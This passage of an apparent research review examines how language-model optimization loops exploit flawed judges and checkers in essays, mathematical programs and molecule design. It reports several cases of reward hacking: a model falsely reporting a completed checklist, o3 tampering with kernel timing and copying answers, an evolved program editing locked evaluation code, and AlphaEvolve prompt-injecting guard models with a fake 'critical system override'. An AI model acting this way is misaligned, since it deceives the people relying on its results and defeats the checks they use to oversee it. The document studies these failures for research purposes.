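The scientists' score for conciseness fell from a peak of 4.8 to 2.3, while the advice gained economic reasoning that the farm data couldn't support. The language models scored the first version 1.1 points higher than the scientists did and the last version 2.5 points higher, even though the loop never received the models' scores. A growing gap between a judge and human raters therefore doesn't by itself show that a loop is exploiting the judge. The two groups' scores peaked only one round apart, so the models' scores could still have been used to decide roughly when to stop, though this was one run on one farm.

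Other loops also improved most in the first few rounds. In *GIER* (2025), a model revised its answers five times. On a fact-checking task, recall of the supporting evidence rose by 8.3%, 5.4%, 1.7% and 0.1% in the first four revisions, then fell by 0.9% in the fifth. On questions about privacy policies, recall kept rising while precision steadily fell.

One remedy is to accept a rewrite only if a judge prefers it. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), answers became wordier when a model kept refining them without this check, and the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. Adding a judge at each step helped. But the judge also adds selection pressure, which replaces undirected decline with a push toward whatever the judge wrongly prefers.

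### Loops with a fresh reviewer

If the inflation in the essay experiment came from the conversation, a judge that sees only the current draft should be harder to game. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested a loop with such a judge on 984 conference submissions. In each of ten rounds, Qwen3.6-35B reviewed the current version of a paper and then edited it in response. As a baseline, the model also rescored the unedited papers.

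| Permitted edits | Score higher after ten rounds | Score lower |
|---|---|---|
| None (rescoring only) | 27% | 28% |
| Not specified either way | 31% | 25% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 22% |
| Anything, including fabrication | 36% | 28% |

The headline figure of 36% is less impressive given that 27% of papers scored higher without any edits. Cosmetic editing had a small but statistically clear effect across the whole set. No human reviewers read the edited papers, so the gain may partly reflect better writing.

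Permission to fabricate didn't help much, and the model hardly used it. It almost always added methodological detail instead of inventing evidence or better results. Hatzel and colleagues suspect that guardrails from later training held the model back, or that the new methods contradicted other parts of the paper and lowered the paper's score.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, ran up to six rounds of review and revision with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. The first revision raised the average score of weak human-written papers from 4.99 to 5.29 out of 10. Some of this gain is probably luck, because the researchers had chosen papers that three reviewer models all scored below 6, and such papers tend to do better on a second scoring. They also looked at 174 complaints that a text edit could have resolved and that the reviewer no longer raised after revision. The revisions had fixed only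 81 of them.

More rounds of revision didn't always raise the score. For papers about the risks and failures of AI models, GPT-5.5's average score was 5.00 before any revision and 4.75 after five rounds.

### Drift toward the familiar

Small edits add up to something unusual only if they keep changing the text in the same direction. A bias in the model can cause this even without any selection among outputs. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) had models pass texts along a chain, each rewriting the previous one's version. Biases too small to matter in a single output could grow over the chain and move texts toward typical levels of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

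Repeated editing can also pull programs toward very ordinary results. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models edit a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit. For comparison, they ran the same chains with classical random mutation, which replaces part of the program with randomly generated code. They counted the distinct structures in each chain, ignoring details such as whether the program turned left or right. The median language model chain had about 10, compared with about 143 for random mutation. Many of the language model chains ended up alternating between two programs.

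This is some of the most direct evidence that a model's prior restrains a loop, since the starting programs and the number of edits were the same. The restraint is fragile, though. The same model averaged 1.7 structures when asked for "a small mutation", but 140, almost as many as random mutation, when told to "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications". Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes kept a single structure for all 300 edits, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 225.

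These chains had no score to select by, and Gurkan and colleagues think selection may push a model out of the patterns it tends to repeat. Selection doesn't always do this, since many later plans in SocioHack's 100-round runs were reworded versions of earlier exploits. The programs were also written in a tiny made-up language that was rare in every model's pretraining data.

Temperature affects how far a chain drifts. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had a Llama model translate 30 news articles back and forth between English and French. At a temperature near zero, the texts lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilized, but at a temperature of 1 they kept getting worse. The model had no score to pursue here either, and none of the self-refinement studies above varied the temperature in a loop with a score.

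### The same number of independent attempts

Ten rounds of refinement also give a model ten chances to find an exploit. To separate the effect of extra chances from the effect of seeing earlier rounds, an experimenter can draw ten independent rewrites of the original and keep the one with the highest score. If the exploit appears as often this way as it does in the loop, it was already common and the history added nothing. If it appears less often, the history made it more probable, which is how a loop goes beyond the bound on best-of-n.

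Pan and colleagues didn't run this control on their essays. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues ran a version of it on a different task in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024). A model had to report whether a team had completed a checklist before an expensive experiment. The team hadn't, but the model earned the reward only if it falsely claimed they had. After each failure, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to do better and tried again in the same conversation.

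GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 independent attempts, so its cheating rate is below about 0.03% (95% confidence), and ten independent attempts would produce cheating at most 0.3% of the time. With repeated attempts in one conversation, 2% of runs ended in cheating. More capable models' cheating rates went from just above zero to as much as 97%, the opposite of the trend Pan and colleagues suggested. Cheating on the checklist takes some planning, which may be why stronger models did it more. In a harder task, where the exploit was to rewrite the reward function, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini succeeded even with repeated attempts.

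The history made the exploit more probable here, but the exploit took only one decision to lie, not many ordinary edits. The feedback pushed toward lying because every honest report got the lowest reward. A judge that mildly prefers longer essays pushes much less strongly.

An exploit that enters the context also tends to stay. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of the earlier games, and hid the answer in a file they could open. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often opened the file only after several games, but once a model had opened it, it almost always did so again. Two other models never opened it. Wahi notes that an exploit in a single refinement loop may spoil only one answer, while one that enters a shared prompt or memory can affect every later task of the same kind.

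Repeated attempts also help with honest search. In *ReAPO* (2026), a small Qwen model tried competition math problems either in independent tries or in pairs, where it tried again if a checker rejected its first answer. Independent tries did slightly better on very small budgets, but on large budgets the pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent tries with about 1.7 times fewer answers. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) likewise found that feeding only high-scoring drafts back into the prompt made better use of a fixed budget than best-of-n.

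A loop that searches better will also start to exploit a judge's flaws sooner, so a fair test of restraint would compare human ratings of drafts that received the same judge score. None of these studies made that comparison.

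## Evolving programs against an automatic checker

The judges in the essay experiment were language models, and the conversation before each verdict seems to have inflated the scores they gave. An ordinary program used as a checker takes no conversation as input and normally gives the same candidate the same score. It can still measure the wrong thing, and language models now write thousands of candidates for such checkers.

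### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, search for computer programs. Google DeepMind (2025) credits AlphaEvolve with more efficient data centers and faster ways to multiply matrices. A team that included the mathematician Terence Tao later tried it on 67 mathematical problems. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the loop:

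1. The user supplies a few simple programs and a checker, which runs a program and returns a number.
2. A language model reads some of the better programs so far and writes modified versions.
3. The checker runs each new program within a fixed time limit and scores it.
4. The programs with the highest scores become the basis for the next round.

These systems evolve code the way EvoPrompt evolves prompts. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and drew millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, but benefits from the strongest models. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it for 36.

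Many of the best mathematical objects have a short description in code, while the numerous mediocre ones that trap an ordinary local search may not. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs "might act as a powerful prior for simplicity and structure". If so, the prior would keep the search away from messy solutions and help it find good ones.

### Search mode

However, in the time a language model takes to write one program, a classical local search can score a huge number of candidates. For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues therefore used AlphaEvolve in *search mode*, where the evolved program searches for a solution instead of being one. Each program starts from the best solution found so far and runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. It may try millions of solutions, and it is scored by the best one it finds.

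The language model's prior then applies only to the search programs. A routine that nudges points at random and keeps every improvement is very common code, yet it will move the points wherever the score rises. Suppose a run makes 1,000 model calls, and each call writes a program that tries a million solutions. The bound on best-of-n limits how much more probable any program can become, but it does not limit the billion solutions those programs try.

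Search mode also makes optimization pressure harder to compare. The same run used 1,000 evaluations if we count programs and a billion if we count solutions.

### A polygon with almost equal distances

In a blog post about the experiments, *math discovery at scale*, Tao describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good" at finding exploits in the checking code. One example comes from a problem posed by Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at equal distance from it.

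The first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve soon placed many of the points in almost the same spot.

An example with eight points shows why this works. Four points lie close together on a circle of diameter 1 and the other four lie directly opposite, with a spacing of δ within each cluster. They form a convex polygon in which each vertex is almost exactly 1 away from all four points in the opposite cluster, and those distances differ by at most about 4.5δ². If the checker ignores differences below 10⁻¹⁰, the polygon passes with δ equal to four millionths, although no vertex has four others at exactly the same distance.

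Georgiev and colleagues replaced this test with a score that they calculated as follows:

1. Scale the polygon so that its diameter is 1.
2. For each vertex, sort the distances to all other vertices and pick the four consecutive ones that lie closest together.
3. Find the largest factor by which any of these four differs from their mean. This is the vertex's error.
4. Divide the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, and judge the polygon by its worst vertex.

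Squeezing the points together no longer helps once the error is divided by the square of the shortest side. If we count the error as zero when all four distances are equal, the worst vertices of the eight-point polygon have an error of about 2.75δ². Dividing by the shortest side would leave about 2.75δ, which still shrinks to zero as the points move together, whereas dividing by its square leaves about 2.75 however small δ is.

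With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is the same distance from three others, but none in which every vertex is the same distance from four. Mathematicians already knew that polygons of the first kind exist.

Other geometry problems needed similar precautions. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that fits around a corner in a corridor. If the checker tests the sofa's position only at certain moments, the sofa can pass through a wall between those moments undetected. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor at all times, and AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the known optimum. In a problem where cylinders must all touch each other, they required the contacts to lie inside a bounded box, because nearly parallel cylinders could otherwise pass the check through rounding errors. Tao's post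 recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks upper and lower limits for every number.

These cases are weak evidence about language models in particular. Any numerical optimizer would push points together if that raised the score, and in search mode the evolved program's search probably produced the coordinates. But degenerate solutions still appeared even though a language model wrote the search programs.

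### Exploits in words

In two experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let the evolved programs call a cheap language model, and the exploits were in plain English. One was a guessing game in which a program could pay to question a model that knew a hidden mathematical function. The model had instructions never to reveal the function completely. AlphaEvolve found questions that led the model to mention the formula in its reply, and the best programs then optimized for getting the formula quickly. The researchers had to restrict the replies to "yes" and "no".

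The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards, played by cheap language models, and three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always lies, one always tells the truth, and the third is truthful only about one of the doors. A program could ask two questions before choosing a door. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should always lead to the $110, but won only $83 on average because the guards got confused by the convoluted logic. It then tried other wordings:

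| Question to the guard | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Original logical question | $83 |
| Same logic, clearer wording | $93 to $94 |
| Request for an "objective fact-check" | $96 |
| Request to answer as the truthful guard would | $98 |
| Claim that a system error requires a truthful answer | $103 |
| Claim that a "critical system override" is in effect | $110 |

Partway through, the model proposed switching to prompt injection, writing text that overrides another model's instructions. The winnings rose with each new kind of question, much like the six-step exploit in the formal argument, where the loop only had to find one step at a time. Random edits would almost never produce a fake system message, but pretraining data describes many of them, so pretraining probably made this exploit easier to reach. The model also showed none of the reluctance that Biddulph and Carroll saw in their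 optimizer models, perhaps because tricking a guard seems like part of the game.

AlphaEvolve also optimized for the score where the score differed from the instructions. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt asked for a construction that works on a grid of any size, but the checker tested only sizes that are perfect squares. One resulting program was optimal for perfect squares and inconsistent for other sizes.

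Exploits are common outside mathematics papers too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, calls reward hacking "a frequent failure pattern". In one user's run, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and redefined its length. Before each run, a second model reviewed the setup for problems, using a list of known hacks. This caught many problems, but new hacks still often emerged during the search.

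### How fifteen models search

Zhang and colleagues found that strong optimizers search locally. They tested 15 models on eight tasks, two each in route planning, prompt writing, equation discovery and packing-rule design. Each run had 30 generations, with 10 new candidates per generation (5 for prompts) and a temperature of 0.7. Parents came from the top fifth of the population.

The average novelty of a model's candidates explained only about 0.1% of the variation in final results. Its performance without the loop explained 10%, and how often it beat the best score so far explained 20%. Novel candidates were more likely to set a new record when the population was already concentrated in one region. In a further test, results on routes and packing got worse as a model that was weaker at refining solutions wrote more of the candidates. Georgiev and colleagues, by contrast, found that occasional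 calls to a cheaper model sometimes helped AlphaEvolve, possibly by adding variety.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0 to 1.3 for two models. On route planning, a model's final routes were better at the temperatures where it improved on parent solutions more often. On equation discovery, the relationship was weaker and could be due to chance.

None of these experiments measures exploitation. Route length and the number of bins used are sound scores with nothing to exploit. A candidate could game the word-overlap scores used in the prompt tasks, but the researchers had no independent measure of quality for those tasks. Local search also differs from restraint, because a model that reliably finds small improvements will also reliably lengthen summaries for a judge that rewards length.

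### Random mutation and independent sampling

A direct test would give random mutation the same checker and the same number of evaluations as a language model. Gurkan and colleagues compared the two without scores, so there was nothing to exploit. Random mutation produced about 270 different programs in 300 edits, while 71% of the language model chains produced fewer than 100. In a loop with a flawed checker, a language model might find fewer exploits simply because it keeps proposing the same programs.

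Developers often don't compare evolutionary systems with a random search given an equal budget. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking, and none included this comparison.

The most careful recent comparison, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), uses a different baseline, independent sampling, and tests three evolutionary methods against it on five tasks. For each method and task, GPT-5 mini wrote 8,000 programs in 40 runs of 200 steps. For the baseline, it wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone.

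Evolving a program used about six times as many tokens as generating one independently, mainly because the prompt contained earlier programs. When the researchers gave both methods the same number of tokens and removed exploits, evolution did better by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 comparisons and slightly worse in another. It did better by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on one geometry task. So with this model, evolution rarely did much better than the best independent attempts.

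That result depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution won by 6% to 59% on the three tasks that Oved and colleagues repeated. The equal-token comparison also stopped at only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' total budget, when their scores were still rising.

### How one exploit takes over a population

Oved and colleagues also reran the winning programs to see whether they had done the task. The table covers the GPT-5 mini runs.

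| Task | What the checker accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data broadcasts | no data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data broadcasts | misreported transfer prices | 2 of 113 |
| Running a language model service | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Two geometry tasks | nothing invalid | 0 of 240 |

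The scheduling exploit made one evolutionary method look five times as good as independent sampling, but without the exploit its lead was 2%. GPT-5 mini won by using the exploit in 3 of 120 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none of 118, a difference that could easily be chance.

The 8,000 independent scheduling programs apparently included no exploit that scored this high, since one would have brought the ratio close to 1. This is only weak evidence that evolution made the exploit more likely to appear. Three evolutionary runs found an exploit among 24,000 programs, or about one in 8,000. At that rate, 8,000 independent programs would include no exploit 37% of the time.

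Evolution made the exploit much more common once it had appeared. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got its score. Gradient training typically needed hundreds of rewards in Lyu and colleagues' runs, but an evolutionary search may need only one success, because it saves the program and shows it to the model again.

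*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a remedy aimed at this step. A second agent reads the code of each program that passes the checker, and the system bars suspected hacks from becoming parents. This keeps the exploits that the agent catches from spreading to later programs, but the model may still write exploits as often as before.

### Attacking the tests and the timer

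When the task is to speed up software, the candidate program often runs alongside the code that tests and times it, so it can tamper with the measurement. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that evolved kernels (small programs for graphics chips) and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Users soon found that some of the kernels did not do the required computation. The company acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check.

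METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a similar case in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 had to make a kernel faster. Instead, it wrote code that interfered with the timing and copied the answer the grading program had already calculated. METR found that o3 hacked far more often on tasks where it could see the whole scoring function. These runs used a single agent rather than an evolving population.

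Long searches can find exploits that short ones miss. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used evolution to find rules for what a language model can drop from its working memory. The checker did not verify basic properties of the output, such as its size, and the search exploited this gap in two structurally different ways. In a longer run, the search also changed evaluation code that was supposed to be locked, but only at iteration 1,264. Markers in the file showed which part the model could edit, but the program that applied the edits did not enforce them. A prior that makes such edits rare could explain the delay, but one run can't establish that. The paper describes evolution with a language model as a "local refiner", so searching close to known solutions did not prevent either kind of exploit.

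*Progress over Points* (2025) protects the measurement more directly. Its candidates are programs that train a small language model as fast as possible. When the environment runs a candidate, it sets the training data, test data and test sequence length, overriding any changes the candidate made to them. After about 900 programs, the best one took 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the previous record. Other programs still gamed the score by changing what the paper calls "core scientific logic".

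### The effect of later training

Pretraining may not be the main reason that models attack tests. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks often rewards a model for passing tests. The two DeepSeek models in the first section differ only in their training after pretraining, yet they cheated at very different rates.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) gives an example from training models for machine learning engineering. On difficult tasks, some models learned to shuffle the contents of the sample submission, a file that comes with the task, and hand it in as their solution. Their reward got stuck at a very low level. The problem was worst in the smaller models, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits took hold only on problems the model could rarely solve. The researchers then had another language model inspect the code before it ran, and gave a reward of −0.5 for any hack it found. They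 don't report how often the models submitted shuffled files before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this example how much of the tendency was new.

Reasoning may also weaken a model's tendency to write familiar programs. In Gurkan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced more varied programs with reasoning turned on. A model that explores more widely has more chances to find an exploit, even if it is no more likely to use one it finds.

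A comparison between an assistant and its pretrained base model should therefore measure exploits per distinct program. If the assistant had a higher rate, later training would be the more likely cause. If it only tried more distinct programs, better exploration could explain the difference in total exploits.

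## Designing molecules: language-model edits and random mutations under one scoring function

Chemists can write a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds or as a line of text. A genetic algorithm can mutate the graph and a language model can rewrite the text, so both can search under the same scoring function with the same number of evaluations. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* lists the scores, which are known to be imperfect proxies: a trained classifier's output for biological activity, a docking score for binding to a protein, and simple formulas for drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. The true reward is a molecule that someone can make and that works, but testing that takes a laboratory, so researchers usually use a second calculation instead.

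### Random edits and language-model edits

The standard genetic algorithm for molecules is Graph-GA. With common settings, it works as follows:

1. Score 120 random molecules from a database.
2. Pick two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. Cut both at random positions and join a fragment of one to a fragment of the other.
3. With a probability of 6.7%, mutate the result by adding or deleting an atom or bond, changing the order of a bond, or replacing one element with another.
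4. After producing 70 offspring, score them and keep the best 120 molecules found so far.

Graph-GA makes random edits, but chemists wrote the rules for them and the algorithm discards invalid molecules, so it too has a weak prior.

In *Efficient Evolutionary Search over Chemical Space with Large Language Models*, Wang, Skreta and colleagues (2024) replaced some of these steps with language models and called the result MOLLEO. In one version, GPT-4 reads two parents with their scores and proposes a molecule that should score higher. If its answer isn't a valid molecule, MOLLEO uses Graph-GA's random crossover instead. Mutation stays random in this version. Two other versions use BioT5 and MoleculeSTM, smaller models trained on chemistry, to edit the best molecules to fit a description such as "This molecule inhibits JNK3." A filter then keeps the offspring most similar to the best molecule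 so far.

Every method had at most 10,000 evaluations per task and ended early if it stopped improving. The table gives the average score of the ten best molecules over a run, as a total for 23 tasks and for three tasks in which a classifier predicts whether a molecule acts on a particular protein. REINVENT trains a small molecule generator by reinforcement learning.

| Method | All 23 tasks | JNK3 | GSK3β | DRD2 |
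|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-GA | 13.8 | 0.553 | 0.788 | 0.964 |
| REINVENT | 14.0 | 0.783 | 0.865 | 0.945 |
| MOLLEO, MoleculeSTM | 14.6 | 0.643 | 0.898 | 0.975 |
| MOLLEO, BioT5 | 15.4 | 0.728 | 0.889 | 0.981 |
| MOLLEO, GPT-4 | 17.9 | 0.790 | 0.863 | 0.968 |

Half of GPT-4's overall lead over Graph-GA comes from four tasks that involve resembling a known drug or matching a specified structure. On the classifiers, which have errors that an optimizer can exploit, its lead ranges from large to almost nothing.

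The loop produced molecules that scored far higher than GPT-4's first proposals. One round of edits raised the average of the ten best JNK3 scores from 0.085 to 0.164, and the full search reached 0.926. Much of this gain came from selection. When GPT-4's proposals were added to a growing pool and none were discarded, its JNK3 result in the table's measure fell from 0.790 to 0.583, close to Graph-GA's.

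Wang and colleagues acknowledge that all their tasks are proxies for real chemical properties. Language models gained more proxy reward per evaluation than Graph-GA, but this does not show whether they exploited the classifiers more or less than Graph-GA did.

### How much is recall

Some high scores come from reusing known molecules. In *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?*, Qin, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-4o mini 50 evaluations on each of the same 23 tasks. With task names, descriptions and known reference molecules, the agent scored 14.44 in total (counting only the best molecule found so far). Without them it scored 4.85, less than REINVENT's 7.06. A fixed program that used no language model and submitted the reference molecules and small variations on them scored 12.16.

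For the DRD2 task, the reference list contains haloperidol, a known drug that acts on this protein and scores about 0.99 immediately. This high proxy reward involves no exploitation, since the drug does what the classifier predicts. Remembering such drugs from pretraining could usefully restrain a model. In this experiment, though, names and descriptions alone raised the total only from 4.85 to 6.07, so most of the benefit came from the molecules the researchers supplied. Recall also can't help with a protein for which nobody has found a drug.

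### Thirty docking runs each

Qin and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of a language model's edits with random ones. They scored molecules partly with a docking program, which fits a molecule into a protein's pocket and estimates how tightly it binds. Lower docking scores mean tighter binding. Each method started from the same 50 molecules, five for each of ten proteins, and had 30 docking runs to improve each molecule. The total score combined the docking improvement with QED, a measure of drug-likeness, and penalized molecules that had little in common with the starting one.

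| Method | Change in docking score (kcal/mol) | Total score | QED |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, one prompt | −0.36 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini agent | −0.81 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Graph-GA | −0.84 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Random single edits | −0.98 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The random editor only attached one of eight small groups, such as chlorine or methyl, to a ring. It did well because the docking formula gives better scores to larger, greasier molecules. Adding one chlorine, bromine or trifluoromethyl group often improves the score by 0.5 to 1.5 kcal/mol.

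Adding halogens may exploit the scoring function, but chemists often make the same change to drug candidates. The edited molecules also stay close to the originals, typically with a Tanimoto similarity (the share of structural features two molecules have in common) of 0.85 to 0.95. There is therefore no reason to expect a prior learned from chemistry papers to suppress this edit.

The agent and Graph-GA had nearly the same total score and the same QED, which is the closest these studies come to comparing methods at equal proxy reward. But QED was part of the score, nobody checked the binding independently, and the agent and Graph-GA had only one run each. Over three repeats of the random edits, the total score averaged 0.636 with a standard deviation of 0.008. The 0.58 in the table is seven standard deviations lower. Chance alone probably doesn't explain that difference, which is larger than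 the gap between the agent and Graph-GA.

MOLLEO's docking results also show little sign of restraint. For the protein EGFR, GPT-4's ten best molecules scored between −14.1 and −14.7 and have around ten fluorine atoms each. BioT5's ten best scored between −15.0 and −15.4 and consist almost entirely of carbon and hydrogen. Graph-GA's best molecule scored −14.4, matching several of GPT-4's, and its top ten have far fewer fluorine atoms. Such greasy molecules tend to dissolve poorly, so I suspect the language models were exploiting the docking formula at least as much as the random edits were. But this evidence covers only a handful of molecules for one protein, and GPT-4 scored worse than Graph-GA on another protein.

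### Control predictors

Renz and colleagues devised a test in 2019 that could settle such suspicions for classifiers. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe and repeat it. Starting with molecules that are known to be active or inactive against a protein, the experimenters split the data into two halves and train three classifiers of the same type:

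- the *optimization* predictor, trained on the first half, whose score the optimizer tries to raise;
- the *model control*, trained on the same half with a different random seed;
- the *data control*, trained on the second half.

If a molecule scores high because of a real sign of activity, all three predictors should score it high. A high score from only the first predictor suggests an error specific to that model or its data.

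Renz and colleagues used three proteins, with 842 molecules (40 active), 667 molecules (140 active) and 842 molecules (59 active). They ran three optimizers: Graph-GA, a small language model for molecules (an LSTM) that trains on its own best outputs, and a particle swarm that searches a neural network's internal representation of molecules. The optimization score kept rising, while the control scores leveled off much lower and sometimes fell.

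Langevin and colleagues found that much of this gap existed before any optimization. They set aside a tenth of the molecules, added close variants and scored them with all three predictors. For the molecules with the highest optimization scores, those scores differed from the data control scores by about 0.3 on average. For EGFR, molecules with optimization scores of 0.5 to 0.6 had data control scores below 0.2. An optimizer would therefore show a gap even if it found ordinary molecules with high scores. During optimization, the control scores never fell below the range expected from this initial disagreement.

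This removes the evidence that the optimizers favor bizarre molecules that the predictor scores too highly. It doesn't help the user, because the score still rises through errors that a second predictor doesn't share. Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks on which the predictors agreed from the start, and began the search from the molecules they had set aside. The large gap disappeared for all three optimizers.

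Even then, many of the molecules were poor. Langevin and colleagues don't rank the optimizers by similarity to known molecules, but they describe the LSTM's results as highly unlike drugs, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulfur–sulfur bonds. They give no such warning for Graph-GA or the particle swarm. So the optimizer most like a language model had the strangest output, although its weights changed during the search and it had apparently learned from only a few dozen molecules. The control predictors didn't detect the problem because they were trained to predict activity, not stability or ease of synthesis.

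I have found no study that compares how much a language model and a genetic algorithm exploit a proxy reward when both reach the same score. Testing this with MOLLEO would take few resources. It would involve training control predictors for JNK3, running both methods, and comparing the control scores of molecules with equal optimization scores.

### Can anyone make the molecule?

Ease of synthesis is a useful independent measure as long as it isn't part of the optimizer's target. The usual SA score is a rough formula, and it is often included in the target. MOLLEO's multi-objective tests, for example, required methods to improve predicted activity, QED and the SA score together. GPT-4 found better combinations than Graph-GA, while the two chemistry models often did worse. Because these tests rewarded a better SA score, they don't show whether language models would propose easier-to-make molecules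 without being asked to.

Restricting the search is a more reliable way to get molecules that chemists can make. *Exploring Synthesizable Chemical Space with Iterative Pathway Refinements* (2025) describes a version of Graph-GA that converts its molecules into similar ones with a known synthesis route. Without using a language model to choose the edits, this version performed about as well as plain Graph-GA on 15 tasks, and its molecules had much better synthetic accessibility (SA) scores.

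Similarity to known molecules also depends more on the design of the method than on pretraining. In MOLLEO, MoleculeSTM edits molecules by gradient descent, with an explicit penalty for moving away from the original, and its edited molecules had an average similarity of 0.76 to their originals. BioT5's averaged 0.17, barely above the 0.11 for random pairs, and GPT-4's offspring averaged 0.43 to the closer parent. Wang and colleagues don't report this figure for Graph-GA's random edits.

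A similarity penalty can be essential when training changes the model's weights. *PairIT* (2026) reports that a molecule generator trained without one collapsed to molecules that exploited errors in the property predictor and had almost nothing in common with the starting molecules. Adding the penalty restored the similarity while activity stayed high. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026), fixing one loophole in the reward created another. The researchers stopped rewarding crystals whose stability they could not judge reliably, but they did not penalize them either, so the model drifted toward such crystals and produced ones made of a single element. The final check was a quantum-mechanical calculation that had not been used in any reward.

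*PMO-Dock* (Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026) looked for exploitation in four newer optimizers with equal docking budgets, none of them a plain genetic algorithm. In ChemLlama, a language model trained on molecules proposes variants of the best ones so far, while Saturn uses reinforcement learning. On tasks that start from a given molecule, these two had average docking scores of 9.90 and 9.91 (higher is better here), so their molecules would suit a comparison at equal proxy reward. The researchers inspected molecules from all four methods by eye and saw no implausible structures. They would notice sulfur chains this way, but not a docking score inflated by one extra chlorine.

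### When the best molecule is unusual

A similarity limit can also block every improvement. In those same tasks, a new molecule counts only if its similarity to the starting one is at least 0.6, and a method that finds nothing better gets the starting molecule's score. On two of the nine test tasks, all four methods got exactly the same score, presumably because none of them improved on the starting molecule. The limit on ease of synthesis reduced Graph-GA's performance much less, probably because it rules out molecules that nobody could use anyway.

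How much is lost by requiring similarity to known molecules also depends on how accurate the score is. Classifiers are less accurate on molecules unlike those they were trained on, so an unusual molecule with a high score may be a discovery or an error. A similarity requirement excludes both, and only an independent measurement can tell them apart. Qin and colleagues want future benchmarks to require a new core structure instead, and to score it with a more accurate calculation of binding.
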